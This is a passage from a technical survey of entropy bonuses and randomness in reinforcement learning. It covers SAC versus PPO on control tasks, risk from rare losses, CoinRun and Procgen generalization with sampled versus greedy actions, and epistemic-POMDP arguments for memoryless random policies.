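With a finite number of actions $A$, the MaxEnt policy gives up at most $\alpha\log A/(1-\gamma)$ in reward, which is the largest possible entropy bonus. This limit holds because the policy's reward plus entropy bonus is at least as high as the ordinary optimum's. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar limit on how far entropy can shift an agent's estimated values from the true optimal ones.

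### SAC against PPO on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC and PPO on six simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. PPO did better on three of them:

- Vehicle: steer a car along a quarter-circle at high speed, using a model that includes tire slip.
- Quadrotor: follow a simple path by setting the speed of each of the four rotors.
- Opencat: walk with a small four-legged robot that has eight joints.

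SAC did better on the other three. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm upright and balances it. In Obstacle2D, it has to reach a goal behind a wall, and in Hopper it moves a one-legged robot forward.

The quadrotor results also depended on how many controls the agent had. In a simplified version, where the agent set only the total thrust and the pitch torque, SAC learned well. With four independent rotors, SAC always failed, while PPO could still succeed. This fits the explanation that precise control requires giving up more entropy when there are more controls, but the full version is also harder to fly for other reasons.

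Obstacle2D shows how PPO can fail without an entropy bonus. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, which draws it to the area just in front of the wall. PPO's policy settled there and became less random, so the agent stopped trying actions that would have taken it around the wall. SAC kept exploring and found a way past. PPO might have found one too with an entropy bonus.

The comparison alone can't show that entropy caused SAC's failures, because SAC and PPO differ in many other ways. For example, SAC reuses old experience, while PPO learns only from recent runs. Automatically tuning α helped SAC on some of the difficult tasks but never made it outperform PPO.

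### Soft and plain values

For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues trained a second, "plain" value estimate alongside SAC's usual "soft" one. Both were trained on the same experience, but the plain estimate left out future entropy bonuses. Only the soft estimate influenced the policy.

They then plotted both estimates over the possible actions in selected states. In one Vehicle state, the car is about to leave the track. The soft values are high across a broad region, and SAC's policy keeps the car moving forward while steering further off course. The plain values are highest in a small region where the car brakes and steers back toward the track, as PPO had learned to do. In a Quadrotor state, the plain values are higher with more thrust from the rear rotor, but SAC's policy provides too little thrust to keep the quadrotor up.

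A broad region of high soft values can also lead the agent to useful states. In Hopper, SAC leaned the robot forward at a stage of training when the plain values favored more stable poses, and this risky lean led to better hopping later. Future entropy also helped the agents in *Viability of Future Actions* by keeping them away from safety constraints. Entropy causes trouble in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks because a state can offer many actions that are equivalent because they are all bad.

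These plots fit the toy problem well, but they cover a few chosen states, and the values are estimates from neural networks. High entropy can also mislead an agent by making those estimates worse. Hussing and colleagues showed this with a one-state task that has two equally good actions, −2 and 2. They gave SAC data only for actions between −3 and 0 and didn't let it collect more. At α = 0.1, the agent correctly settled near −2. At α = 0.15, its broader policy sampled actions it had no data on, the network greatly overestimated their value, and the policy drifted toward them. Perfect value estimates would prevent this failure but wouldn't remove the trap in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem. The vehicle and quadrotor experiments don't distinguish between these two causes.

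### Switching off future entropy

Zhang and colleagues used the plain values to build a variant called SAC-AdaEnt. In each state, it samples several actions and compares their soft and plain values. If the two lists are similar enough, the policy update uses the soft values as usual. Otherwise it uses the plain values.

The update still rewards entropy in the current state but ignores the entropy available in later states. In the toy problem at α = 1, this change would raise the share of correct first actions from 43% to 88%.

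| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

(Average return ± standard deviation.)

This is better evidence against entropy than the comparison with PPO, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The Quadrotor improvement is fairly clear, but in Vehicle the difference is about as large as the spread between runs. The same change also helped soft Q-learning, another MaxEnt method, on both tasks.

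Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. Comparing the two lists of values properly requires knowing them for every action in each state, which is unrealistic when there are many controls. Their similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, is also crude. The lists (−100, −101) and (−101, −100) rank two actions in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99995.

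Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) had already urged caution about future entropy in *Do You Need The Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*. They removed parts of SAC one at a time and concluded that including entropy in the value estimates can obscure the task reward. Choe and Kim (2025), however, added future entropy to PPO in *Maximum Entropy SoftMax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, with separate estimates for reward and entropy, and reported better performance and generalization in various environments.

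### Rare, large losses

Entropy can also do damage that barely affects the average return. Theorem 4.2 of Ashlag and colleagues concerns the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of runs. For both policy entropy and state entropy, given any positive entropy coefficient and any amount $M$, there is a task where the regularized policy's CVaR is $M$ lower than the ordinary optimal policy's.

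The proof uses two actions with nearly the same average reward, one of which carries a rare, large loss. For example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1.01, while a risky one gives 2 with probability 0.99 and −98 otherwise, for an average of 1. An agent without the entropy bonus always chooses the safe action. At α = 1, a MaxEnt agent chooses the risky action almost half the time. Its average return is only 0.005 lower, but its average over the worst 1% of runs is about −48 instead of 1.01. If the risky rewards are changed to 102 and −9,998, the risky action's average is still 1, but the MaxEnt agent's average over the worst 1% of runs falls to about −4,970.

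The comparison reverses if the safe action's reward is 0.99. An ordinary agent would then always take the risk, and its worst 1% of runs would average −98, while the MaxEnt agent's would still average about −49. Neither agent accounts for the spread of returns, so the ordinary one avoids the rare loss only when the safe action happens to have the higher average return. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on entropy for protection against rare losses, but it doesn't show that entropy usually makes them worse.

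### Deciding where and when to be random

SAC's automatic tuning uses one coefficient for all states and typically targets an average entropy of −1 nat per action dimension. (Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous.) *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) points out that the number of available actions changes how strongly entropy affects the policy. No single coefficient can correct for this if some states have more available actions than others.

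Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, also object to requiring the same randomness everywhere. Their algorithm, DSAC-E, learns separate values for reward and future entropy and constrains the total entropy of a trajectory, which the agent can distribute unevenly. On a simulated humanoid it scored 12,542, compared with 9,336 for SAC and 6,869 for PPO. The paper's 2026 conference version reports higher returns than the baselines across ten tasks, including robotic manipulation and vision-based driving.

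DSAC-E would still fall into the toy problem's trap at α = 1, because its policy update adds the two values back together. It differs mainly in how it chooses α. For the humanoid, Zhan and colleagues got the best results with an entropy budget that averages −20 nats per action dimension. A Gaussian policy with that entropy has a standard deviation of less than a billionth, so the algorithm will keep lowering α as long as the policy is noticeably random. Lowering the entropy target in the same way in the older algorithm that DSAC-E builds on produced over a third of DSAC-E's improvement over it.

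Hussing and colleagues do vary α by state, but their aim is to make separate training runs produce similar policies. SAC trains two value networks, and their method, QED, raises α in states where the two disagree. Across 18 control tasks, QED made policies from different runs about two orders of magnitude more similar on their measure, with little or no loss of return at well-chosen settings. But it never lowers α below the level that automatic tuning would choose, so it can't provide the extra precision that Zhang and colleagues' critical states require. Gupta and Kumar, in *Is the Trust Region Necessary?*, adjust α over the course of training, also using disagreement between two value networks.

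Other recent robotics work keeps a single entropy target but changes its level. *FlashSAC* (2026) sets the target to match a standard deviation of 0.15 for every action dimension in every task, compared with about 0.09 under the usual rule. *FastDSAC* (2026) sets it higher still, at zero, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24. In a basketball task for a humanoid with 61 controls, some runs with the usual target got stuck at returns of around 300 because the policy lost its randomness before the robot had learned to coordinate its body. Others came close to the best return, and the average was about 650.

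## Entropy bonuses and random actions on CoinRun and Procgen

An agent that has learned to play some levels of a video game may still fail on new ones. The worst-case theorems about entropy don't cover this problem because the score is an average over new levels. The evidence therefore comes from experiments. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether randomness helps, partly because adding randomness to an agent changes several things at once.

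### The CoinRun experiments

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, which later became the first game in Procgen. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels it completes. The standard agent was trained with PPO and an entropy coefficient of 0.01. After 256 million steps on 500 levels, it completed 99.2% of the training levels but only 80.3% of held-out ones.

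They then added randomness in two ways. In one set of runs they varied the entropy coefficient. In the other they used epsilon-greedy noise, which sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one. More noise slowed learning, so they trained for 512 million steps, with three runs per setting.

Both changes improved success on held-out levels by similar amounts, and by more than any of four standard remedies for overfitting: penalizing large network weights, randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout), covering parts of the image with colored rectangles, and batch normalization. Cobbe and colleagues plotted the noisy agents' success rates but didn't list them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gains. For comparison, the standard agent reached 97.8% on held-out levels when trained on 16,000 levels.

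The comparison with the other remedies wasn't entirely equal, since the agents with a weight penalty, for example, trained for half as long as the noisy ones. The standard agent also began to overfit after about 200 million steps, so stopping it early would have slightly reduced the advantage of noise. Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining high noise with the other remedies, and they expected smaller gains in games that are already random.

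An agent training on CoinRun has many chances to memorize the levels. An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, according to OpenAI's blog post *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, so an agent trained for 512 million steps on 500 levels attempts each level roughly 10,000 times.

### Mazes that agents memorized despite the noise

Eight months earlier, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting two good objects and avoiding two bad ones before picking up a key that ended the episode. A perfect score was 2.1. The agents sampled their actions and trained with an entropy bonus. The researchers drew the bonus's coefficient at random between 0.0001 and 0.05 for each run.

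In the simplest maze, an empty room, the best agents scored a perfect 2.1 on their training levels, however many they had. On held-out levels, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100 and 2.0 after 1,000. Sampled actions and an entropy bonus therefore didn't prevent overfitting. The bonus may still have reduced it somewhat, but the researchers didn't train agents without the bonus for comparison.

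Zhang and colleagues also tried two other sources of randomness, random starting positions and sticky actions. With sticky actions, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed for Atari games, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They set the probability of a repeat to 25%.

To test how much the agents could still memorize, they randomly swapped good and bad objects in each training level. No general rule can predict these swaps, so an agent has to remember the levels to score well. In the empty room, agents trained with random starts or sticky actions still learned these levels almost perfectly. In mazes with long corridors, combining random starts with sticky actions improved scores on held-out levels, but the agents still overfit seriously.

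Noise didn't reliably expose the overfitting either. When the researchers added sticky actions or random starts to the training levels only at test time, overfitted agents still scored well. Sticky actions usually move an agent only slightly off its route, and the network had also learned to act correctly near the route. An agent can therefore be robust to noise in its own actions and still fail on a new level.

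The CoinRun and maze results are compatible, because noise can improve performance on new levels while falling far short of preventing memorization. Neither study shows why noise sometimes helps.

### Training data, regularization and escape

Randomness can affect a score on held-out levels in three ways:

- It changes the training data. An agent that sometimes acts randomly visits states away from its usual route and has to learn how to continue from them.
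- It regularizes the policy. An entropy bonus penalizes the network for being very confident, which may keep it from fitting accidental details of the training levels.
- It changes the agent's behavior at test time. A random action can free an agent that would otherwise repeat the same mistake until time runs out.

The experiments combine these effects differently:

| Change | Training data | Pressure on the policy to be random | Test-time actions |
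|---|---|---|---|
| Larger entropy bonus | Changes | Yes | Change if the agent samples |
| Epsilon-greedy noise | Changes | No | Change if the noise stays on |
| Same trained policy, sampled instead of greedy | Same | Same | Change |

Entropy bonuses and epsilon-greedy noise produced similar gains in CoinRun. Epsilon-greedy noise doesn't push the policy itself toward randomness, which suggests that this pressure isn't essential. Both gains could come from more varied training data, or from random actions that free a stuck agent at test time, if the noise stayed on.

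Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, separated noise in the data from noise in the policy update. They studied noise inside the network, not an entropy bonus. In their main method, the network compresses each image into a noisy internal code and is penalized for the information it keeps. They switched this noise off while the agent collected experience, because a badly timed random action can end an episode and prevent the agent from seeing the rewards that would have followed. The agent still sampled its actions, but from a less noisy policy.

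On CoinRun with 500 training levels, the best version used the noise in only half of each policy update, and it did better than a version with no noise in the update. Noise can thus help by regularizing the policy even when it isn't added to the agent's behavior. With dropout, however, the version without extra noise in the update did better, probably because dropout made the updates too erratic.

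The same researchers also trained agents to pass through one, two or three rooms to reach a goal. Making the agents' actions less random slightly hurt performance in single rooms but improved it in the longer layouts. Random actions may help an agent get out of trouble, but they have more chances to do harm in a long task.

In the maze study, one agent got stuck even though it sampled its actions. After training on 10 levels, it started a new maze in the top left corner, picked up a nearby object and stayed in that area until time ran out after 200 steps. Its score implies that it walked into walls 48 times. Its random moves were too few or too poorly directed to take it anywhere useful.

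In other tasks, a little randomness is enough to help. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), a paper on automated planning, notes that noise in choosing actions helps a policy avoid going around in circles but makes the results harder to interpret. Its alternative is a deterministic agent that remembers which states it has visited and takes the best action that leads to a new one. This also avoids loops, so randomness is a substitute for memory here.

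### Sampled and greedy actions in eight games

Keshari isolated the effect of test-time randomness by running the same trained networks with sampled and greedy actions. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, always with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. For each game he used two network designs and three random seeds for each design, which gave 48 trained policies. He tested each policy on 100 held-out levels, for 384 episodes with sampled actions and 384 with greedy actions. A uniformly random agent played the same levels.

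| Game | Random agent | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

(Average return on held-out levels.)

In Miner, the sampled policy scored about five times as much as the random agent, while the greedy version scored about half as much as the random agent. Both results held in all six runs. A researcher who tested only greedy actions would conclude that the agents had learned nothing useful for new levels.

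The CoinRun result is relevant to the 2018 experiments. A completed level is worth 10 points in the Procgen version, so the same networks completed about 57% of levels with sampled actions and 36% with greedy ones. The random agent completed 33%. Randomness at test time can therefore make a large difference to held-out success in this game without changing what the agent has learned. Keshari's agents had trained far less than the 2018 agents and were probably more random, so the effect may have been smaller in the earlier experiments. Reporting scores for both sampled and greedy actions would have shown how much of the gain from entropy came from this effect, but Cobbe and colleagues didn't report both.

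Greedy actions probably did so badly in Miner partly because the agent got stuck in loops. Suppose an agent is next to a wall, nothing else is moving, and the agent's policy gives a probability of 0.4 to walking into the wall and 0.3 to each of two moves away from it. A greedy agent walks into the wall, and because the image doesn't change, it keeps doing so until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions gets away in fewer than two steps on average.

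Greedy actions did better in all six FruitBot runs. The robot in that game keeps moving forward through gaps in walls, so it can't get stuck in one place in the same way, and a random sideways move can cause a collision. Greedy actions also did better in five of six runs of BossFight, where the player has to dodge shots. These explanations fit the games, but Keshari didn't record how often agents were stuck and presents loops only as a plausible mechanism. A memoryless agent may also benefit from randomness because it can't tell which of several possible levels it is in.

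### Actions that do the same thing

Greedy actions might also have failed because several Procgen actions can have the same effect. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the player left. Suppose the policy gives each of these a probability of 0.2 and gives the only action that moves up a probability of 0.3. The policy then moves left 60% of the time, but the greedy rule always moves up because that is the most probable single action.

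To find such duplicates, Keshari collected 400 states per game from random play. He copied each state, tried all 15 actions from it, and compared the images, rewards and episode endings over the next five steps. He treated actions as equivalent if their results were identical in every sampled state.

He then tested a merged greedy rule, which adds up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable behavior. In the example, it would move left. The rule changed the agent's behavior on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist, but scores fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner, from 3.57 to 2.71 in CoinRun and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. Only FruitBot had a higher average than with ordinary greedy actions, and the difference wasn't significant.

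This makes split probabilities an unlikely explanation for the failures and loops a more likely one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the merged rule has problems of its own. The merged rule also lowered the StarPilot average by 3.2 points, although the two rules should nearly coincide there. It may merge actions that have the same effect in states reached by random play but different effects in states a trained agent reaches, and it keeps actions separate if they are equivalent only in certain states.

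### What entropy figures and gaps can show

Duplicate actions also inflate policy entropy. An agent that always moves left but picks evenly among three equivalent actions has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, even though its behavior is predictable. In Keshari's measurements, the share of entropy that came from choices among equivalent actions ranged from 32% in Dodgeball to 66% in FruitBot and Miner. Merging equivalent actions in each state lowered FruitBot's entropy from 2.08 nats to 0.70.

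An entropy bonus can therefore increase measured entropy without making the agent try anything new. It can also favor a move just because more actions produce it. If two moves are equally good but three actions produce the first and only one produces the second, the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy picks the first move 75% of the time.

Researchers sometimes take high entropy as a sign that an agent hasn't finished learning. Keshari tested this using a threshold of 2 nats, out of a maximum of 2.71. Entropy exceeded the threshold in six of the eight games, but in four of those the sampled policy was significantly better than random play. Average entropy on Miner was 2.09 nats, or 77% of the maximum. Measured entropy also depends on which states the researcher includes. For StarPilot agents trained for 25 million steps, it was 2.15 nats over the first 1,024 steps of testing and 1.58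 over a sample of all visited states.

The generalization gap can be just as misleading, because it can be small when agents do poorly on the training levels too. Switching from sampled to greedy actions in Miner reduced the gap from 1.55 to 0.61, but the greedy agents scored only 1.21 on training levels, about the same as random play. In CoinRun, the gap with sampled actions was 0.02 because the agents did equally poorly on both sets of levels. The 2018 agents had a gap of 19 percentage points but completed about 80% of new levels.

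The gap between training and held-out levels can also grow while performance on held-out levels stays about the same. Keshari trained additional Heist agents for 25 million steps, with 256 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 16. With sampled actions, their average return on training levels was 6.94, compared with 4.42 for the shorter runs, but their return on held-out levels hardly differed (3.00 compared with 2.88). The random agent scored 3.15, so neither group had learned anything that measurably helped on new levels.

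A random agent is a weak baseline, however. Cobbe and colleagues set the zero point of Procgen's normalized scores by training an agent with the image hidden. That agent can still learn habits such as running to the right. In the easy version of CoinRun the zero point is 5, so Keshari's sampled score of 5.72 is only slightly above it. In Dodgeball it is 1.5, higher than the 1.09 his agents averaged, even though they had clearly beaten the random agent. The Miner score of 5.93 is still well above that game's zero point of 1.5.

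### Limits and the missing experiment

Keshari's agents were weak by Procgen standards. They averaged 0.19 on held-out levels, on a scale where 0 is roughly the blind agent's score and 1 is close to the best possible. He kept training short and left out the usual reward scaling.

He trained agents for 25 million steps in only three games. They scored 3.00 with sampled actions and 0.92 with greedy actions in Heist, 20.96 and 22.79 in FruitBot, and 27.87 and 29.62 in StarPilot. Sampling still helped a great deal in Heist, but he did not train agents for that long in Miner or CoinRun, the other two games where it had clearly helped.

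Six runs per game also leave considerable uncertainty. The sampled scores in BigFish and BossFight were above the random agent's in every run, but the differences were not significant after Keshari corrected for testing eight games. The choice of test levels can also change a conclusion. When he compared the two network designs on held-out Heist levels at 25 million steps, one random selection of levels gave a p-value of 0.028 and another 0.27. He wrote his analysis plan after seeing initial results, but before the analysis he reports.

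The choice between sampled and greedy actions also affects the wider literature. Keshari examined the public code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions for the kind of agent he studied. In nine, the testing code doesn't specify how to choose actions, so it inherits sampling from a default or from the training code. Six report a running average taken during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy.

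This doesn't make the published scores wrong, because sampling tests the policy that the algorithm trained, and these projects treat training and held-out levels alike. But some of a new method's reported improvement in held-out scores could come from a change in how random the agent is at test time.

Recent work does little to settle whether entropy bonuses help on new levels. Keshari never varied the entropy coefficient, so his results concern how to run a trained policy rather than how much entropy to reward. Choe and Kim come closer to answering the question. They reported better generalization with a version of PPO that also rewards future entropy, but their method changes both how the agent accounts for entropy and how much entropy reward it receives.

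Nobody seems to have repeated the CoinRun experiment on Procgen with several entropy coefficients, testing each agent with both greedy and sampled actions. If a larger bonus improved both scores, the agent would have learned something more general. If it improved only the sampled scores, the benefit would probably come from randomness at test time, and a developer might get it more easily by adding a little noise to a trained agent's actions.

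## Guessing image labels: why limited training can make random or adaptive behavior optimal

An agent that sees the full state and knows how its environment works never needs to act randomly, but random actions at test time sometimes help agents on new game levels. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to limited training. An agent can see everything relevant in a new level and still not know what it means, because its training levels were consistent with more than one interpretation. The argument is about average return on new tasks, not the worst case, and they introduce it with a task close to ordinary image classification.

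### An agent that repeats its mistake

The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten categories, and has to name the category. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture, up to a limit of 20 steps. The picture determines the label, so the state is fully visible.

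Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 of these pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. To rule out poor exploration as an explanation, they gave the agent the outcome of every possible guess for every training picture in advance. On new pictures, the agent's first guess was sometimes wrong. A wrong guess doesn't change the picture, so the agent repeated it until time ran out.

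Two variants did as well as DQN on the training pictures and better on new ones. One used DQN's first guess and, if that was wrong, guessed at random from then on. The other worked by elimination, naming the most likely label, then the next most likely, and so on. The random-guessing variant is the cleaner comparison because its first guess always matches DQN's, so its whole advantage comes from what it does after a mistake. The elimination variant used a separately trained classifier.

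An ordinary classifier gets one try per picture, so it should always name the most likely label. Allowing more tries changes the best strategy for pictures the agent is unsure about, even though the pictures and labels are the same. A better network would make fewer mistakes, but if it always named the label it thought most likely, it would still repeat its wrong guesses.

### The hidden part of a visible task

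A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent's observation may not reveal the full state. Ghosh and colleagues construct one from the agent's epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could remove. Let $D$ be everything the agent could learn in its training levels. Updating a prior belief about which environments $\mathcal M$ are plausible with $D$ gives a posterior $P(\mathcal M|D)$, the probability of each environment after training.

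In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by sampling an environment $\mathcal M$ from this posterior. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends. It sees the state $s$ but not which environment it is in, so the full state of the POMDP is the pair $(\mathcal M, s)$.

In the guessing task, each $\mathcal M$ is a rule that labels every picture and fits the training set. The agent sees the picture but doesn't know which rule is correct. In a video game, each $\mathcal M$ would likewise cover the whole family of levels, not just one.

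Proposition 5.1 connects this construction to test performance:

$$J_{\text{POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M|D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal M$. The right side is the expected test return, given what the agent knows. To compute it, one takes the policy's return in every environment that the data leave possible and weights each by its posterior probability. To compute the return in the POMDP, one draws an environment with those same probabilities and runs the policy in it. Both calculations are the same average, which is the whole proof. The policy with the highest return in the POMDP is therefore the best one to use at test time, and Ghosh and colleagues call it Bayes-optimal.

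The result holds only if the true environment is drawn from the prior. It also concerns an average over possible environments, so a Bayes-optimal policy can still do badly in the actual one. Finally, it covers a single test episode. The true environment stays the same across episodes, so an agent that kept its memory between them could keep learning about it.

### Three labels and a square root

Suppose that after training, the agent assigns probabilities of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21 to three labels for a new picture. There is no discounting and no time limit. An agent that works by elimination, from the most to the least likely label, needs one, two or three guesses with these probabilities, for an average of 27/21, or about 1.29.

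A memoryless agent has to use the same probabilities $\pi(y)$ for every guess. If the correct label is $y$, it needs $1/\pi(y)$ guesses on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a particular number. Averaged over the possible labels, this is

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is correct. Raising $\pi(y)$ slightly reduces this sum at a rate of $p(y)/\pi(y)^2$. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the optimum, no such trade can help, which requires $p(y)/\pi(y)^2$ to be the same for every label. Therefore

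$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\sqrt{p(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\sqrt{p(y')}}.$$

In the example, the square roots are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the agent guesses the three labels with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

| Strategy | Needs memory | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Yes | 1.29 |
| Square-root policy | No | 2.33 |
| Uniform guessing | No | 3 |
| Probability matching | No | 3 |
| Always the most likely label | No | Infinite (never succeeds in 24% of episodes) |

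Probability matching means guessing each label with the probability that it is correct. Each label then adds $p(y)/p(y) = 1$ to the sum, so the average episode length always equals the number of labels, the same as guessing uniformly at random without looking at the picture. The square-root policy does better because it guesses unlikely labels more often than they are correct, which shortens the very long episodes.

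The result depends on the discount factor, which sets how much later guesses count. At 0.99, the best probabilities are 0.579, 0.284 and 0.137, almost the same as before. At 0.5 or less, the best memoryless policy for these three labels is to always guess the most likely one, because an agent that guesses wrong forever then loses at most 2 points.

### Memory or randomness

The elimination agent is the best of these agents, and it is deterministic. This is an instance of a general result about POMDPs, that some deterministic policy is always optimal if it can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, including the outcomes of its own actions. In the epistemic POMDP, the best policy generally needs this memory because early observations in an episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in.

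An agent needs randomness only if it has no memory, and sometimes not even then. If one memoryless policy is optimal in every environment consistent with the data, the agent can follow that policy. It can also do without randomness if its actions leave visible traces. For example, if each wrong label disappeared from the screen, an agent that used only the current image could also work by elimination.

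Ghosh and colleagues build on *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), in which Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan studied agents whose sensors can't distinguish certain states. Their example has two actions and two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The correct action is different in the two states.

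Let $R = 1$ and the discount factor be 0.9. An agent that could see the state would earn 10. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns at most −8, because it is right at most once and wrong on every step after that. Choosing by coin flip earns 0 on average. An agent that alternates between the two actions earns at least 8, since it can be wrong only on its first move, but it must remember its last action.

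Singh and colleagues point out that all of these differences grow without limit as $R$ increases. Confusing just two states can therefore reduce an agent's return by any amount, and so can restricting it to deterministic memoryless policies. Randomness recovers only part of the loss. The agent can't identify the state because of its sensors in their problem and because of its lack of training in the guessing task, but the mathematics is the same.

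### Policies that are probably optimal

Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for the best policy for a single environment, such as the training levels. Ghosh and colleagues use two small examples to show that such a policy can perform very badly even if that environment is likely.

Proposition B.1 concerns a policy that is optimal with probability close to 1. The agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch, for a reward of 1 in environment A and $-c$ in environment B. Suppose B has a probability of 1% and $c$ is 200. Always switching is optimal with 99% probability, but its average reward is −1.01 per step. A uniformly random agent averages −0.505.

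This is a weak argument for randomness, because the random agent does better only by taking the bad gamble less often. Always staying is deterministic and loses nothing. An agent that remembers its rewards can do much better by switching once and continuing only if the reward is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its average return is 97, compared with −101 for always switching.

Proposition B.2 adds another kind of switch and makes the two environments equally likely. Switch 1 gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, and switch 2 gives −2 in A and 1 in B. Each switch averages −0.5, so the best memoryless policy is to stay, which is optimal in neither environment. A method that only chooses or mixes the two environments' optimal actions cannot find this policy. Memory again removes most of the difficulty, since an agent that tries switch 1 and changes to switch 2 after a negative reward gets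 an average total reward of 98.5.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is better, even though it was worse in every training zoo. In this case, the best response to uncertainty is to use a more reliable strategy without adding randomness.

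### When MaxEnt RL gives the right answer

Proposition B.3 describes a case where an entropy bonus produces exactly the right amount of randomness. Take a one-step bandit in which action $k$ pays $r_k$. With an entropy coefficient of 1, the MaxEnt policy is proportional to $e^{r_k}$. This is also the square-root policy for a guessing task in which action $k$ is correct with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{2r_k}}{\sum_j e^{2r_j}},$$

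because the square root of $e^{2r_k}$ is $e^{r_k}$. The softmax policy for the bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, for example, is also the best way to guess without memory which of two answers is correct if the first has a probability of 88%.

The proposition comes from a more general result in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019). In that paper, an agent repeats a task until it produces a target trajectory, which is a particular sequence of states and actions. The agent knows only the probability $p(\tau)$ that each trajectory $\tau$ is the target. If its policy stays the same between attempts, the expected number of attempts is the average of $1/\pi(\tau)$ under $p$, so the best policy again has $\pi(\tau)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(\tau)}$. MaxEnt RL finds this policy if the total reward for a trajectory is $\tfrac12\log p(\tau)$.

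Lemma 4.1 in that paper shows that some reward for individual steps leads to this policy, provided that the agent can achieve the required distribution over trajectories. As the paper acknowledges, the proof doesn't show how to find that reward. Lemma 4.2 gives a specific reward for tasks where success depends only on where the agent ends up. The agent needs a reward only at the last step, equal to half the logarithm of the probability that the final state and action are the desired ones.

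To check the result, Eysenbach and Levine generated ten five-armed bandit problems, each with a random belief about which arm was the target. They set each arm's average reward to half the log of its probability of being the target, and the MaxEnt agent converged to the policy that finds the target in the fewest expected attempts. Because they derived these rewards from the solution, the experiment confirms the algebra and shows that the agent can learn from noisy rewards, but it isn't evidence that designers normally use rewards of this form.

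They suggest that MaxEnt RL may work well in practice because it always solves some problem of this kind. But that problem may not be the one the agent faces. Getting the right policy for the three labels would require rewards that already encode the agent's beliefs about a new picture, and a reward for correct answers on training pictures doesn't encode them.

The motivating example is a physician who treats a patient with an unknown illness, trying another medication each time one fails. Like the elimination agent, this physician remembers which medications have failed. The square-root policy would be right for a physician who forgot every earlier visit.

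### When randomness is blind to uncertainty

Proposition B.4 shows how being random in the wrong places can hurt an agent's performance. In its example, the agent goes left or right at each junction of a binary tree. The goal is either the leftmost or the rightmost exit, with equal probability. Any other exit sends the agent back to the start.

The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first junction and then keeps going in the same direction. It reaches the goal on half of its attempts, so it needs two attempts on average. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same exit, so it never reaches the goal in at least half of the possible environments.

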